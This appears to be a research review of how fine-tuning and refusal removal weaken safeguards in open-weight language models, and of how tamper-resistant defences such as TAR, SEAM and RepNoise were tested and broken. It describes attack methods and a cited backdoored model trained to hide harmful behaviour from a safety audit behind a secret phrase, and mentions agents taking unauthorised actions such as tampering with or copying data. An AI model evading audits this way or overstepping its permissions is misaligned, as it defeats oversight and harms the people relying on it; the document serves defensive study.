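| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Hossain and colleagues | Average StrongREJECT score (0 to 1) | 0.35 | 0.85 |

The figure of 0.35 probably overstates a typical accident, because Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful result with harmless data too.

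Studies from 2026 differ on how much LoRA fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards, and even on whether it weakens or strengthens them. *HyperSafe* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA fine-tuning raised average rates of harmful answers from 1–5 percent to 19–31 percent. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training on school mathematics problems weakened safeguards substantially, though less than training on harmful data did. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), however, a small Llama model refused 95 percent of harmful requests after LoRA training on harmless data, up from 82 percent before.

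Part of the disagreement comes from differences in how much of the model is changed and how much data it is trained on. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on harmless Alpaca examples. Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 6.2 percent. After training on 100 examples, it was 75.4 percent with full fine-tuning and 2.4 percent with LoRA. With 5,000 examples, LoRA raised the rate to 44.8 percent for Llama but only 9.1 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

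The 75.4 percent looks as bad as the result of deliberate removal, but that model had also lost general ability. Its MMLU score fell from 68.6 to 55.0 percent, and with 5,000 examples it fell to 28.0, close to the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing. A developer who tested that model before using it would have noticed the damage. The LoRA copy trained on 5,000 examples still scored 65.3. It is more worrying in practice because it appears to work, so its owner has no obvious reason to check whether it still refuses harmful requests.

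Differences in measurement explain more of the disagreement. For *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council fine-tuned four small models with LoRA on five harmless datasets, on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. For the four datasets with checkable answers, they judged each result by how well the model had learned the task, as a practitioner would. Harmful responses generally rose during the first pass or two through the data and then fell. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as when they started, and only the smallest, a 1-billion-parameter model, was less safe on average.

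Some of the alarming results were measurement artefacts. Models trained on multiple-choice science questions learned to reply to everything with a single letter, including requests for help with crimes. Llama Guard 3, which graded the responses, labelled many of these letters unsafe. Results also varied between tests. After training on mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was less harmful than the original on one set of requests and more harmful on another. A single score, without a check that the model still writes sensible answers, is therefore weak evidence of whether fine-tuning has accidentally weakened its safeguards.

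Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal. Deliberate removal works by rewarding the model for answering harmful requests, but harmless data contains no such requests. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model forgets its safety training, or that practice at being helpful works against that training. Other researchers have attributed the effect to particular examples that happen to push the weights in a direction that undoes refusal.

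Guo and colleagues tested that last idea by picking the 100 harmless examples that conflicted least with safety. Full fine-tuning on these still raised the Llama model's attack success rate to 52.7 percent, compared with 76.2 percent for a random selection, so avoiding conflicting examples reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. The researchers think the internal signal for refusal survives, but the signal for complying overtakes it in the last few layers.

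Their most persuasive evidence is that beginning the reply with an apology such as "I'm sorry" restored much of the refusal with no further training. Attack success fell from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in one eroded Llama model and from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in another. They also copied the final layer's activations from a safe model into an eroded one, which restored 96.9 percent of its preference for refusing. This experiment is less informative because the final layer's output almost entirely determines the next word, so copying it was bound to transfer most of the behaviour.

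*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless examples contain nothing for a toxicity filter to detect, so a provider cannot screen for this kind of damage in the usual way, whatever its cause.

### Repairing a fine-tuned model

A company that accidentally weakens a model's refusals can sometimes restore them with a little more safety training. When Guo and colleagues tried this, ten safety examples reduced attack success to zero in models fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough for models fine-tuned on 5,000. Scores on tests of knowledge and comprehension mostly held steady, although one Llama model lost more than ten points on a reading test. The quick recovery suggests that fine-tuning had not erased what the models had learned about harm.

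Qi and colleagues had less success adding safety examples during fine-tuning. With 250 safety examples mixed into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 31.8 percent without them. With 1,000, the rate was 22.1 percent, about four times the rate before fine-tuning. The studies used different models and graders, so comparing them doesn't show whether it is better to repair a model during training or afterwards.

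Another group of methods restricts what an adapter can change. SafeLoRA compares a model's base version with its safety-trained version to estimate which changes made it safe, then adjusts a finished adapter towards those changes where it differs from them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they had trained on mathematics. The safest setting cut harmful responses from 6.9 to 2.5 percent but lowered accuracy at mathematics from 68.5 to 49.7 percent. A gentler setting kept accuracy at 67.8 percent, with 3.2 percent harmful responses. On science questions, though, SafeLoRA left an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model less accurate and more harmful than ordinary LoRA did. A deployer would have to test the method on its own model and task before relying on it.

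*HyperSafe* does not change the fine-tuned weights. It corrects the model while it runs, using an extra network about 3 to 4 percent of the model's size. The paper reports harmful answer rates below 1 percent on all 12 datasets held back for testing, with accuracy within one percentage point of the fine-tuned model. These are the best figures among the repairs described here, but they hold only if the operator keeps the extra network switched on.

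### Why a repair does not bind an adversary

All of these methods work only if whoever controls the fine-tuning or runs the model chooses to use them. Hossain and colleagues make this point about defences applied during or after fine-tuning, which they regard as mainly useful to companies that sell fine-tuning as a service. Someone with downloaded weights can train an ordinary adapter, leave out the safety examples and run the model without any correcting network, which takes less work than using the defences and no extra skill.

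Some methods also fail even when they are used. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* tested SaLoRA, another adapter designed to preserve safety. After training on harmless data, the small Llama model refused 99 percent of harmful requests. When a small part of the training data was harmful, attacks succeeded 84 percent of the time on Llama and 88 percent on Qwen, compared with 94 to 96 percent with ordinary LoRA.

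A repaired model can also lose its safety again. Guo and colleagues gave some models extra safety training on about 10,000 refusals, which brought attack success to zero. Full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it to 59.6 percent in the Llama model and 67.5 percent in the Qwen model. If a model is repaired with more safety training, the next person who holds the weights could try to remove it in the same way, and could use harmful examples too.

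A company that sells fine-tuning can impose safety measures, such as mixing safety examples into every customer's data or testing each model before the customer can use it. Qi and colleagues tried mixing in safety examples to counter a deliberate attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones cut the rate of harmful answers from 91.8 to 23.0 percent, but the model was still far less safe than the original.

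Researchers also showed how a customer could defeat a safety audit. They trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when a request contained a secret phrase. It gave harmful answers to 4.2 percent of ordinary test requests, so it would have looked nearly as safe as the original in an audit. With the phrase added, it gave harmful answers to 63.3 percent. OpenAI could still have caught the model in use by filtering its answers.

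## Before-and-after studies of models with refusal removed

Refusal removal doesn't train a model on new answers, so in principle the copy should differ from the original only in which requests it refuses. Researchers check this by running the same tests on both.

### The safety gap

A model can help someone do harm only if it both agrees to help and knows how to. At FAR.AI, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combined the two in one score, which they call effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is how much that score rises when someone removes the safeguards:

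effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

safety gap = score after removal − score before removal

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are mostly harmless, but they serve as a proxy for knowledge that would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers, as judged by StrongREJECT. The researchers wrote a new set of 1,111 such requests because existing sets mostly covered ordinary crime.

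The researchers checked which of the four answer letters the model gave the highest probability and ignored the text it wrote, so that refusals would not hide its knowledge.

Each original and its altered copies were tested with the same questions, grader and method of reading answers, so the alteration is the only likely cause of a large change in score. The models fine-tuned on harmful data were also all trained on the same 51 examples. Comparisons between model sizes are less controlled, because the Llama models come from three releases (3.1, 3.2 and 3.3) and the largest was too big for the researchers' usual set-up. They fine-tuned a compressed version of it and failed to make a good copy with refusal removed.

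The table gives the biology results for Llama 3, with each score calculated from the published accuracy and compliance.

| Llama 3 model | Accuracy of original | Score of original | Score with refusal removed | Score after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 57% | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 3B | 66% | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 8B | 73% | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 70B (Llama 3.3) | 82% | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
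| 405B | 85% | 0.03 | not tested | 0.68 |

Neither kind of alteration changed accuracy by more than a percentage point, so almost all of the increase in score came from compliance. In the 8B model, removing refusal raised compliance from 0 to 98 percent. Altered copies of larger models scored higher because they complied more often and answered more accurately. With refusal removed, compliance rose from 67 percent in the 1B model to 99 percent in the 70B model, and accuracy rose from 56 to 82 percent.

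The original 1B and 405B models scored 0.01 and 0.03, so testing only the originals would have made them look about equally safe. After the same harmful fine-tuning, the 405B model scored twice as high as the 1B model.

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models grow. Their figures support this over the whole range, with the gap after fine-tuning rising from 0.32 for the 1B model to 0.65 for the 405B model. Between the 8B and 70B models, however, the gap fell from 0.53 to 0.49 after fine-tuning and from 0.73 to 0.66 after refusal was removed. The 70B model's gap was smaller because the original already answered 18 percent of the dangerous biology requests, not because the altered model was safer than the altered 8B model. A regulator who ranked models by the gap alone would therefore reward weak safeguards. The score after removal is a better guide to what someone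 can get from the weights.

The Qwen 2.5 models showed a similar pattern. Removing refusal from the 72B version raised compliance with biology requests from 21 to 98 percent and left accuracy at 84 percent. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, answered 74 percent of the requests before anyone altered it, so it had little refusal to remove.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer model releases and found that refusal was not uniformly harder to remove from the newer ones.

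The safety-gap score's main weakness is that it measures accuracy and compliance on different questions. Nobody checked whether the answers to the dangerous requests were correct. A model that answered every request with nonsense and guessed on the multiple-choice test would still score about 0.25. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* that the score may be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. It could also be too low, because the datasets are small and, they note, may not bring out everything a model can do.

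### What happens to general ability

Broader tests of knowledge also show little loss. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 MMLU questions, before and after suppressing refusal. Five scores changed by less than a point, and four of those rose. The sixth model, Qwen3-32B, lost 2.1 points.

The researchers also suppressed a randomly chosen direction in each model, to see how much any such interference would lower scores. This barely changed Qwen3-32B's score, so the 2.1 points it lost when refusal was removed may be a real effect of the removal, although a difference that small on 1,000 questions could also be chance. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) found that MMLU scores were preserved in every model it covered, even with a stronger edit.

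Multiple-choice tests can miss damage to longer answers. The models could write no more than four tokens in the 1,000-question test. Dombrowski and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Haiku rate answers to 100 open-ended trivia questions. The 8B Llama model's score fell from 93 to 70 percent after harmful fine-tuning, even though its accuracy on the biology questions had not changed. It scored 92 percent when refusal was removed instead. The other Llama models gave similar results, so refusal removal seems to damage ordinary answers less than fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples.

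Models that reason at length before answering lose more ability when refusal is removed. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, suppressed refusal in four such models and typically found a relative loss of 5 to 30 percent on harmless reasoning tests. A model that had scored 80 would drop to between 56 and 76. The method also produced compliance less reliably than it does in models that answer straight away. This is the best evidence that removing refusal reduces ability, and it comes from the kind of model that now leads on difficult tasks.

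Truthfulness may be another exception. Arditi and colleagues, who identified the refusal direction, found that removing it barely changed scores on most standard tests but lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which the popular answer is wrong. The drop could mean that an altered model is more inclined to agree with common misconceptions, or that some of the questions are close to subjects that models refuse.

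All of these findings come from models much smaller than the largest open-weight models, which have more than a trillion parameters. The reasoning models had between 7 billion and about 20 billion, and Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusal from models of up to 72 billion. Larger models might lose less, as they did in the trivia test after fine-tuning, but these studies didn't test models large enough to confirm it.

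### Willing but unable

In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) removed refusal from three sizes of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder to separate unwillingness from inability. They wanted realistic examples of insecure code to train software that detects security flaws, so they asked each model to introduce a common database flaw into 70 safe programs. They ran every test three times.

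The original 14B model refused every request. With refusal removed, it refused none and succeeded on 88 percent of the longer programs and 97 percent of the short ones. The original model already had this ability, but no test of that model would have found it.

The 3B model, by contrast, had rarely refused in the first place, and removing its refusal did not help. Its success rate went from 32 to 25 percent on the longer programs and from 50 to 48 percent on the short ones, differences small enough to be chance. Its failures came from a lack of ability rather than refusal. When the researchers read them, they found that the model had often copied out the safe program and added a comment, or edited the wrong part.

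The 7B model allows a more direct check on whether the edit adds any ability. The original refused 73 percent of the requests involving longer programs and succeeded on about 81 percent of those it attempted. The altered copy attempted every request and succeeded on 90 percent, so it did roughly what the original would have done if it had agreed. The original refused only 5 percent of requests involving short programs, although the instruction was the same, so a test on short programs alone would have suggested that refusal hardly mattered.

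The study covers only one flaw, one programming language and one family of small models. The task is also fairly easy, since the model only has to make a known kind of mistake in a program someone else wrote. But the study's measure of success is stronger than most, because two of the researchers inspected every program that automatic checkers had flagged. Young cites another study with a similar result, in which removing refusal raised unsafe compliance from 10 to 47 percent but raised the score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50.

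### Side effects where there was nothing to refuse

A copy can keep the original model's knowledge and still make different judgements. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested for this with a task unrelated to harmful requests. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and used a fixed set of analysts' notes and a written debate to predict whether a company's shares would rise or fall. It also stated its confidence and wrote a sentence arguing against its own decision.

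The study covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks. Four models each made five predictions per company per week, 21,600 in total. Two of the models were originals, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, and the other two were altered copies of them.

Three effects appeared in both families. The altered copies predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Their sentences arguing against their own decisions were longer, by an average of 4.0 words for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Those sentences also contained more concessions, such as "although", and fewer words of doubt, such as "risk" or "uncertainty", which fell from 3.7 to 2.7 per hundred words in Gemma and from 3.5 to 1.3 in Qwen.

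On a scale from 0 to 1, average stated confidence rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by 0.008 in Gemma. Although Gemma's average barely changed, the share of its predictions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16 to 30 percent. Neither altered copy showed more skill at predicting share prices than its original.

The original models made all 10,800 of their predictions without refusing, so any consistent difference between an altered copy and its original had to be a side effect of the edit. With harmful requests, the original refuses and the copy answers, so it is hard to tell whether the edit changed the answers the model would have given or only removed the refusals.

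Fafuła also ruled out several other explanations. The models ran on the same software with the same prompt and evidence, and one publisher had made both altered copies. Weekly share price movements are nearly unpredictable, so a difference in predictions was unlikely to reflect a difference in skill. The rising market doesn't explain the difference either, because both models in each pair had the same information about it and the altered copies were more optimistic in falling weeks too. General damage to the altered copies is an unlikely cause because every reply had the required format, and the Qwen copy followed the detailed instructions as well as its original did.

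A check of the inputs showed that the altered Gemma model came with an outdated prompt-formatting file, which garbled its instructions. Fafuła threw out the results and reran the model with the correct file. An earlier pilot had suggested that removing refusal made a model generally less doubtful, but its two models had been compressed with different tools, and the later comparison, which avoided this problem, did not confirm the finding. Other studies of downloaded copies may contain similar unnoticed errors.

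The evidence is strongest for the finding on optimism, which Fafuła had predicted before collecting the data. The findings on length and wording were exploratory, and the list of doubt words was compiled after the run. All the decisions came from one role, in Polish, over 18 weeks. The publisher has not fully disclosed how it makes its copies, and the study included no randomly edited model for comparison. The study therefore shows that these copies differ from their originals in ways unrelated to refusing, but not that losing the refusal signal caused the difference, since another edit of the same size might have had the same effect.

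In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's internal activity and measured whether the model detected it. Suppressing refusal had the side effect of improving detection, after allowing for false alarms, in all five models tested. The largest gain in each model ranged from 15 to 58 percentage points, although the average gain in one model was negligible. For comparison, the researchers also suppressed a random direction, which mostly gave no improvement, so the effect seems to come from refusal itself.

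The side effects of removing refusal matter more when a model can act. *ToolAlignBench* (2026) gave models tools and documents that suggested wrongdoing by an organisation. The original Mistral 24B model contacted outsiders about it in 27.5 percent of cases, and removing refusal cut that rate by 99 percent. Other unauthorised actions, such as tampering with data or copying it out, became less common in altered Gemma and Mistral models but more common in altered Llama and Qwen models. Someone deploying an altered copy as an agent therefore can't predict its behaviour from results for another model family.

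### Copies of uneven quality

Carleo and colleagues made their own altered models and rejected any that failed a quality check, but people who download a copy depend on whoever made it. In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) tested four such copies against their originals on 30 small security tasks, such as finding a flawed function or confirming that a repair worked. As agents, the models read files and ran commands in a closed environment.

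| Model | Original's success rate | Altered copy's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The recorded runs don't support the idea that safety training held the original Gemma models back, even though the results look that way. The original 31B model never refused, and it read the right files but then often failed to name the right function. The altered Gemma copies also did better on ordinary programming tasks, which suggests that they differed from the originals in general ability or in how well they worked with the test software.

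The altered Llama model, by contrast, was close to unusable as an agent. It failed at using its tools in 124 of 150 runs, compared with 35 for the original. A test that only counted refusals would not have shown either the improvement in Gemma or the damage to Llama. None of the models, original or altered, solved the hardest tasks, which required demonstrating a flaw or verifying a repair.

A later paper, *Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026), compared newer models on harder tasks involving real software flaws. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 17 of 78 web-application tasks, and a published copy with refusal removed solved 14. On 120 tasks involving flaws in other software, the original solved 17 and the copy 19. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. An altered copy of GLM-5.3-Flash beat the original on one of the two test sets, but the original did better on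 the same tasks when outside companies hosted the models.

In 41 cases across the study, an altered copy succeeded where its original failed. The researchers found no refusal by the original in any of these cases, but they searched only excerpts of the transcripts. They also note that "abliterated" is the publisher's label and doesn't establish that removing refusal was the only change. The security results therefore apply to these particular copies and don't establish whether removing refusal generally helps or hurts performance.

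### How far to trust the graders

Most of these studies use software to decide whether a model complied, and some methods agree with human judgements more than others. Young cites a comparison that measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Searching for stock refusal phrases scored 0.37, WildGuard, a widely used classifier, scored 0.61, and language models trained as judges scored about 0.81.

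Altered models may be harder to grade than originals. In a separate comparison of six unmodified models, phrase-matching came within 5.5 percentage points of GPT-4's verdicts. In Young's tests, which included altered models, phrase-matching and WildGuard gave similar refusal rates on average but differed by about 7 points for a typical model. Nobody has checked WildGuard against human judgements of altered models, so it is unclear which method was more accurate.

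Automatic checks of accuracy have problems too. Carleo and colleagues used three established programs to detect the database flaw in code from their altered models. Of the 630 outputs, 473 were flagged by at least one program but only 71 by all three, so the researchers inspected the flagged code by hand. They did not inspect the unflagged outputs, so they may have missed some successes.

Errors of this size are too small to explain a rise in compliance from 0 to 98 percent, but they could easily account for a five-point difference between two altered copies, or between an older model and its successor.

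## Stress tests of safeguards built to survive tampering

Since 2024, several research groups have trained language models to keep their safeguards when someone alters the weights. The first results looked good, but later tests broke the best-known of these defences, sometimes by rerunning the original attack with little change.

### What such a safeguard can achieve

Someone with full access to a model and enough data and computing power can probably change any of its behaviours eventually, so a realistic defence aims to make the change require a lot of effort. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares evaluating such a defence to rating a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. A claim that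 a model resists tampering is similarly hard to interpret unless the developer states which kinds of change and how much effort it covers.

The cost a safeguard can impose has a ceiling, because an attacker will take the cheapest route to the ability they want:

attacker's cost = the smaller of (cost of removing the safeguard, cost of getting the ability another way)

A safeguard can add no more to an attacker's costs than the price of getting a comparable model without safeguards some other way. Suppose, using invented figures, that removing a safeguard costs $1 million but training a comparable model from scratch costs $200,000. The safeguard then adds at most $200,000, or at most $200 if another developer has published an equally capable model whose refusals can be removed for that amount. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) built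 part of this limit into their definition of an attacker. They assumed that the attacker would not spend a significant fraction of the computing used to pre-train the model, since anyone with that budget could train a model without safeguards.

The ceiling also falls over time. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an Effective Altruism Forum post on biological risk, works through the arithmetic using estimates from the research group Epoch. Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold each year, and hardware performance per dollar improves about 1.4 times. Together they cut costs by a factor of about 4.2 a year. A safeguard that is meant to stay beyond an attacker's budget for several years must therefore satisfy:

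cost of removal today > attacker's budget × (yearly fall in cost)^years

For a safeguard to hold for three years against an attacker with $10,000, removing it would have to cost about $740,000 today if both hardware and algorithms improve, or about $27,000 if only hardware does. The post's author considers algorithmic progress too irregular to extrapolate with confidence.

Two further points in the post suggest that the real barrier is lower. Training from scratch uses a lot of data unrelated to the intended misuse, whereas fine-tuning may need only the relevant part. AI agents are also getting better at the engineering involved, so an attacker's lack of skill offers less protection than it used to. The author concludes that safeguards in the weights are best understood as a way to gain time for other defences.

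A safeguard that fails against determined attackers could still prevent accidents. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates the problem of hardening a model against careless fine-tuning from that of stopping motivated attackers of varying skill and budget. Most of the tests below concern attackers.

### TAR: rehearsing the attack

The method Tamirisa and colleagues developed, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and attacks it repeatedly during training. The training program fine-tunes a temporary copy on harmful data, as an attacker would, and checks how safe the altered copy is. It then adjusts the original weights so that a similar attack would achieve less. Writing θ for the model's weights, the program looks for the θ that minimises:

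λ₁ × average of L_safety(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_ability(θ)

The average is over a set of simulated attacks. L_safety is low when the model is still safe after an attack. L_ability is low when the unattacked model still predicts ordinary text well and its activations on that text stay close to their values before TAR. The two λ values set the weight of each goal.

The choice of L_safety mattered a lot. When the researchers rewarded the model for giving the attacker a high training error, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then quickly fell. They got better results by rewarding uncertainty, meaning that the attacked model spreads its probability over many possible next words. This eventually impeded the simulated attacks from beginning to end.

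Tamirisa and colleagues mainly used TAR to suppress knowledge relevant to weapons. They tested it on the biosecurity questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice test used in the safety-gap study, where guessing would score 25 percent. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5 percent. RMU, an established unlearning method, cut this to 31.2 percent, but the score averaged 64.9 percent across 26 fine-tuning attacks, so most of the knowledge came back. With TAR, the score was 28.1 percent before the attacks and averaged 35.2 percent afterwards.

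TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals than at keeping knowledge suppressed. In the paper's results table, attacks after fine-tuning succeeded 72.5 percent of the time on the ordinary refusal-trained model and 63.9 percent of the time on the TAR version (61.7 percent in the paper's text).

### SEAM and representation noising

Wang, Zhu and Wang, in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, tried to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Their method, SEAM, uses gradients. A gradient shows how each weight would have to change to raise or lower the model's error on a given example, and training consists of many small steps that follow it downhill. SEAM computes one gradient for harmful answers and another for ordinary ones, then trains the model to reduce the similarity between them:

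L_self-destruct = cosine similarity (gradient on harmful answers, gradient on ordinary answers)

The similarity is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If they are opposed, every step that makes the model better at harmful answers makes it worse at everything else. Two further terms raise the model's error on harmful answers and preserve its refusals. The refusals should survive light training by an attacker, while heavy training should break the model. Wang and colleagues give the example of a broken model that answers a request for bomb-making instructions with disconnected words.

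An earlier version of the paper, *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), lists two limitations. The method needs a set of harmless examples to represent the model's general ability, and the researchers assumed fairly typical fine-tuning attacks. They left open whether an attacker could pursue one harmful task while deliberately preserving the model's other abilities.

Representation noising, or RepNoise, is meant to leave nothing in a model that an attacker could use. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, trained a model to make its activations on harmful questions and answers resemble random noise at every layer, penalising any remaining difference. According to Qi and colleagues' summary of the tests, the model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The RepNoise researchers acknowledged that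 sufficiently aggressive training could break the defence, and they considered only attackers who use fine-tuning. TAR and SEAM share that restriction.

### Small changes to the test

Qi and colleagues retested the published TAR and RepNoise models. They mostly used attacks that each defence was supposed to withstand, and they checked their set-up with the original researchers.

The original RepNoise tests always used the fine-tuning examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three training settings, the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama 2 model after the same attack. They repeated three attacks on TAR in the same way. The TAR paper had reported that two of them failed completely and the third raised biosecurity accuracy to about 45 percent. In the repeated tests, each attack raised accuracy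 above 60 percent in at least one of its five runs, close to the model's accuracy before TAR.

The original figures fell within the range that Qi and colleagues observed, so they were not wrong, but each was only one result from a wide range. An attacker can repeat a failed attack and keep the best copy. Replacing the original researchers' custom training software with a widely used public program also made the attacks more consistent.

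Qi and colleagues exposed a weakness in the first published TAR model without attacking it, by changing how they tested it. The model had scored about 25 percent on the biosecurity questions, which suggested that it had lost the knowledge. That test gave the model bare questions and compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and graded its written answers, accuracy rose above 45 percent. Dombrowski and colleagues had used letter probabilities so that refusals would not hide a model's knowledge, but in this case the method missed knowledge the model still had. A second TAR model no longer had this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

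The average result in an earlier version of the TAR paper concealed another failure. It covered 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same fine-tuning approach on the same dataset with different settings. Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves found that LoRA largely defeated TAR, but only two of the 28 attacks used it. Since LoRA is the cheapest common way to fine-tune a model, those two results deserve far more weight than the average gives them.

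Qi and colleagues then tested whether the defences had removed harmful knowledge. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its ability to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning the TAR model on text it was supposed to remember, which contained no weapons-related material, restored most of its biosecurity accuracy. Harmless data cannot teach a model about pathogens, so the knowledge must still have been there. This result is more damaging than the repeated runs because it contradicts the explanation of why the defences should work.

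Qi and colleagues also found a likely reason why some attacks on TAR had failed. The model's error jumped at the start of fine-tuning, probably because the first updates were so large that they damaged the model. When the researchers adjusted the attack to avoid the jump, it succeeded consistently. TAR's designers had chosen their training objective partly to prevent a defence that worked only in the first few steps, but TAR seems to have had a similar weakness.

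The defences may still make attacks harder in some cases, and Qi and colleagues do not dismiss them. They recommend that developers state exactly what a safeguard covers, design attacks against the particular defence, repeat each attack and report the worst result. *TamperTest*, a testing framework, tracks safety and ability throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after.

### A limit on slowing the attacker down

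Rosati and colleagues counted how many fine-tuning steps it took to restore biosecurity knowledge in defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At the slowest training speed they tried, the TAR model still scored only 31 percent after 510 steps. At faster speeds, it passed 60 percent within 66 to 126 steps. RepNoise failed after 30 to 40 steps at those speeds, so TAR required two to three times as much work from the attacker, but that is still very little work.

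Their 2026 paper also offers a theory of how far this approach can go. For a standard training method, it gives this bound on the number of steps, k:

k ≥ (L × d)² / ε²

Here d is the distance between the released weights and the weights the attacker wants, ε is how close the attacker needs to get to a finished result, and L measures how sharply the model's error can curve as the weights change. Sharper curvature forces the attacker to take smaller steps. Doubling L or d quadruples the bound. A defender can do little about d, because pre-training has already brought the weights close to those needed for most tasks, so L is the term left to increase.

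Rosati and colleagues built a defence, SpecDef, to raise L as far as they liked. It enlarges some of the model's weights, which makes training extremely slow, and inserts layers that cancel the effect on the model's answers. Applying it to ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds.

They then proved that an attacker who understands the defence can restore fast training by enlarging the model, and that the resources needed grow only in proportion to the model's size. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training, including their own. The researchers conclude that future safeguards will have to work differently. The result rules out the obvious approach of making fine-tuning slower and slower until attackers give up, but it doesn't show that every possible safeguard must fail.

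### Attacks that need no training

If a model already has the harmful knowledge, an attacker may not need to fine-tune it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested this in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) by applying refusal removal to models protected with SEAM and TAR. They trained the protected models themselves and used both methods to preserve refusals, so their results don't cover the version of TAR that suppresses weapons knowledge.

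The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on BeaverTails, a published set of harmful requests.

| Model | No attack | Any of 96 variants succeeds | One preselected variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 13% | 85% | not reported |
| With SEAM | 2% | 73% | 58% |
| With TAR | 5% | 26% | 6% |

Kuo and colleagues made 96 variants of the refusal-removal edit and counted a request as answered if any of the resulting copies answered it. By that count, copies of the SEAM model answered 73 percent of the requests, but no single copy answered that many. An attacker would have to try each request on up to 96 copies and recognise the useful answer to match that rate.

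Many attempts can make a weak attack look strong. If each of 96 variants had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.99^96, or about 62 percent. More attempts also increase the effect of the grader's mistakes, since one wrongly flagged answer among the 96 counts as a success.

The last column is closer to what happens when someone publishes an uncensored copy, because they publish a single file. Kuo and colleagues used the one variant that worked best on a separate set of requests. SEAM still failed badly, answering 58 percent of the requests. The TAR model answered 6 percent, compared with 5 percent before the attack, so nearly all of its apparent rise to 26 percent came from having many attempts. With ten preselected variants, the figures were 70 percent for SEAM and 15 percent for TAR.

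Testing a single variant can also understate the danger. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the variant chosen in advance broke the SEAM model only 8 percent of the time, but the best five together reached 90 percent. A persistent attacker would soon notice the failure and try another variant. The right figure for a risk assessment therefore depends on whether the concern is a casual user with one downloaded file or a determined person with time to experiment.

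Two of the paper's tables report the same 96-variant test of TAR but give different results, 62 and 68 percent on AdvBench and 33 and 77 percent on HarmBench. Nothing in the paper explains the difference, so none of these four figures can support a claim about TAR. The 96-variant BeaverTails results for the 8-billion-parameter models are the same in every table that reports them.

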